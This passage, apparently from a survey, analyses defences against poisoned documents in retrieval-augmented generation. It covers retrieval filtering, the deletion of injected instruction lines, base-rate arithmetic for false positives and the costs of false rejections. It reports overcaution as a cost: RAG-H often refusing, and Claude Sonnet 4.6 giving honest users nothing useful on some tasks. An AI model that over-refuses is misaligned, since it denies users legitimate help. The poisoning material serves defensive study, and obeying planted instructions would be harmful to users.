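| 10 | 10 | 6.79 | $0.00096 | $0.00065 | 74.4% | 72.7% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 8.66 | $0.096 | $0.00083 | 78.0% | 76.8% |

Each simulated source covered 60% of the questions, so finding four answers should take about 4/0.6 = 6.7 calls, close to the 6.79 measured with ten sources. For a million questions and 1,000 sources, stopping early would cut the bill from $96,000 to $830 and lower accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. It could also add delay, because the system has to check whether one source has an answer before querying the next.

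These prices exclude the cost of estimating reliability. Testing each of 1,000 sources with 200 questions takes 200,000 calls and costs about $19 at the same price per call. Hwang and colleagues note that the estimates need periodic updates, but even monthly updates would be cheap.

### A defence that saved time by refusing

Ceraku (2026), in *RAG-H*, tested several layers of defence for security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. Analysts there search collections of threat reports from government agencies, security companies and blogs. RAG-H works in four stages:

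1. When a document enters the collection, the system checks its signature, format and source. It rejects documents with low trust scores and labels those with middling scores as low confidence.
2. For each question, it makes a shortlist by similarity, then reranks it by how much support each document has from the rest of the collection.
3. Before answering, it deletes lines that look like instructions to the model. It also checks its own answer.
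4. If the overall trust score is too low or it finds a contradiction, it refers the case to an analyst.

The test collection had 300 documents, 90 of them poisoned. GPT-4o-mini answered 100 automatically generated questions, using five retrieved documents for each. With the defence, the median share of poisoned documents among those retrieved fell from about 60% to about 40%. Poisoned documents made up 30% of the collection, so retrieval still selected them disproportionately often.

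Ceraku concludes that the checks on entry and at retrieval together reduced the harm most, and that checking the answer added a smaller benefit. The experiments can't confirm this, because they compare only the complete system with an unprotected one. They also count the poisoned documents retrieved rather than the corrupted answers.

The defence added only milliseconds to retrieval, and the total time per question fell. The unprotected system often wrote long answers, while RAG-H frequently stopped early and refused or referred the question. RAG-H was less accurate than the unprotected system on both the clean and the poisoned collection, partly because refusals counted as wrong answers.

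The shorter times are therefore weak evidence that the system is efficient. A system that refused every question would be even faster, and the measurements leave out the time an analyst would spend on each referred case.

### Good documents removed without an attack

TrustRAG's clustering forms two groups even when none of the documents are malicious. Zhou and colleagues found that in this case it kept only about half of the documents without the test for shared wording, and 67% to 88% with it, depending on the question set and embedding model. After clustering alone, answer accuracy ranged from six points below ordinary RAG to two points above it.

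Removing a document does not always reduce accuracy, because the document may be irrelevant or unreliable. *The Price of Safety* therefore measures false alarms and changes in accuracy separately. In tests without an attack, Jiao and colleagues found that GuardRAG removed 11.4% of the original documents. When they added near-identical copies of correct passages, it removed 27.2%, but accuracy stayed the same because the copies held nothing new. Accuracy fell only when they added paraphrases instead.

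Defences that keep every document can also lose information. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o and no attack, RobustRAG's keyword method was 25 to 31 points less accurate than ordinary RAG.

### When poisoned pages are rare

As an illustration, suppose 2% of 10,000 retrieved pages are poisoned, and a filter has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate.

| | Poisoned pages | Good pages | All pages |
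|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Removed | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Kept | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |

Only 180 of the 670 removals, or 27%, are correct. The filter is still useful, since it lowers the poisoned share from 2% to 0.2%. But anyone who treats a removed page as proof of an attack will usually be wrong. In general, with a poisoned share p, recall r and false-positive rate f,

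share of removals that are correct = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Security researchers call the underlying mistake the base-rate fallacy. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a paper on RAG poisoning defences, cites Axelsson's work on this fallacy in intrusion detection.

The false-positive rate in this example would have to fall to about 1.8% for half of the removals to be correct. At GuardRAG's rate of 11.4%, only 15% of removals would be correct even with perfect recall.

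When attacks are rarer, the filter removes far more good pages for each poisoned one it catches. The Common Crawl scan found about eight affected pages in a million. At that rate, the same filter would remove about seven of the eight, along with 50,000 good pages. Pages retrieved for a commercially valuable question may be poisoned far more often, so a developer would need to estimate the rate for the product's own searches.

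### Rejections over a long research session

False rejections accumulate over a long session, just as missed attacks do. In another illustration, a research session sends 40 legitimate queries, and a query check has an independent 2% chance of rejecting each one. The chance of at least one false rejection is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

To keep the chance of losing at least one legitimate query in a 40-query session below 10%, the check could reject no more than about 0.26% of legitimate queries. The embedding threshold in the power station experiment rejected 9.1%. At that rate, a 40-query session would lose between three and four legitimate queries on average, and about 98% of such sessions would lose at least one.

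Real rejections are probably not independent. An agent whose topic requires many changes of subject might have ten queries rejected, while another has none. Fewer sessions would then be affected than calculated, but some would be badly affected.

Wrongly rejecting a search query does little harm if it is the third search for purifier reviews, but it might matter if it is the only search about ozone. A false rejection can also ruin the whole answer, as when Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave honest users nothing useful on the OpenClaw tasks, or when verification prompts stopped agents from naming a clear winner.

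### Who bears the cost of false rejection

Different checks reject different kinds of good material. A cluster filter mostly threatens well-known facts that many pages repeat, so another good page may survive. Source scores and tests for agreement are hardest on sources with few others to confirm them:

- New sources have no record, and a low starting score gives them fewer chances to earn a better one.
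- A local newspaper may be the only publication to report a council decision, so nothing else confirms it.
- Sources in minority languages may have no expert ratings, and language models may judge their text less accurately.
- User-written pages often get a low score as a group, whatever the individual writer knows.

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply to specialised topics, because there are few references to check against. None of the studies described in this section reports false rejections separately for these topics, so it is unknown how much good material is lost.

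Average quality scores can hide a large loss to a few users. Suppose 95 of 100 questions have good answers on established sites, and the other five, such as how to repair a discontinued heater, have answers only in forums. A system that blocks forums might fail on all five and answer the rest as well as before, so its average score would fall by only 5%. The small drop in quality when Co-STORM stopped using eight user-written sites is compatible with this pattern, although the published averages can't confirm it.

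RA-RAG partly avoids the problem because a source with a low score can still contribute when better-rated sources don't cover the question, whereas a fixed cut-off would always exclude it.

### Choosing a response to a failed check

Blocking pages is worthwhile when a poisoned page would do much more harm than losing a good one. The filter in the illustration removes 490 good pages to catch 180 poisoned ones. If each poisoned page would do harm H and losing each good page does harm L, the filter prevents more harm than it causes when 180H > 490L, or when H is more than about 2.7 times L. A poisoned page that could make an agent send money would easily meet that condition, but one of ten restaurant reviews probably would not.

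A system can also block only part of a page. RAG-H deletes suspicious lines and keeps the surrounding facts, which loses less good material than blocking the whole page. But its rules also target attention-grabbing warnings, so it could delete a real warning, which a threat report may well contain.

Lowering a page's weight adds almost no computation or delay once the system has a score, and it keeps the page available if no other source answers the question. It works well for doubtful pages on well-covered topics, where better evidence can outweigh them. It does little if the attacker wrote all the relevant pages, because lowering all their weights equally still leaves the attacker's answer with the most support.

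Repeating a search requires another set of checks. If 10% of searches fail a check and the system repeats each of those once, the total number of searches and checks rises by about 10%. Repeating is worthwhile when the first results miss the topic or when a rejected query only needs clearer wording. It is a poor response to planted pages that match the meaning of the question, because the new search will probably retrieve them again.

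Warnings use little computing and leave the decision to the user, which is reasonable when the stakes are low and the user can check the claim. However, if 73% of warnings are about good pages, as in the illustration, many users will learn to ignore the warnings. A specific warning, such as "only one forum thread recommends this restaurant", would probably help more than a general note about unreliable sources.

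Human review usually takes the most time. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each of the 670 flagged pages, the work would take about 22 hours, 16 of them on good pages. Ceraku limits this work by requiring more review for actions with more serious consequences. RAG-H logs descriptive summaries automatically but requires an analyst's approval for recommendations. For drastic steps, such as disconnecting a computer from the network, it also requires a minimum level of evidence. This division seems sensible because a wrong summary is easier to correct than a wrongly disconnected hospital server.

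Most consumer products can ask only the user, not an analyst, and the user may have less information about the sources than the system does. But the user is still the best person to say what the question meant. If honest reviews recommend different purifiers for quiet bedrooms and for heavy smoke, asking the user whether quiet or smoke removal matters more takes a few seconds and may resolve the disagreement without rejecting any reviews.
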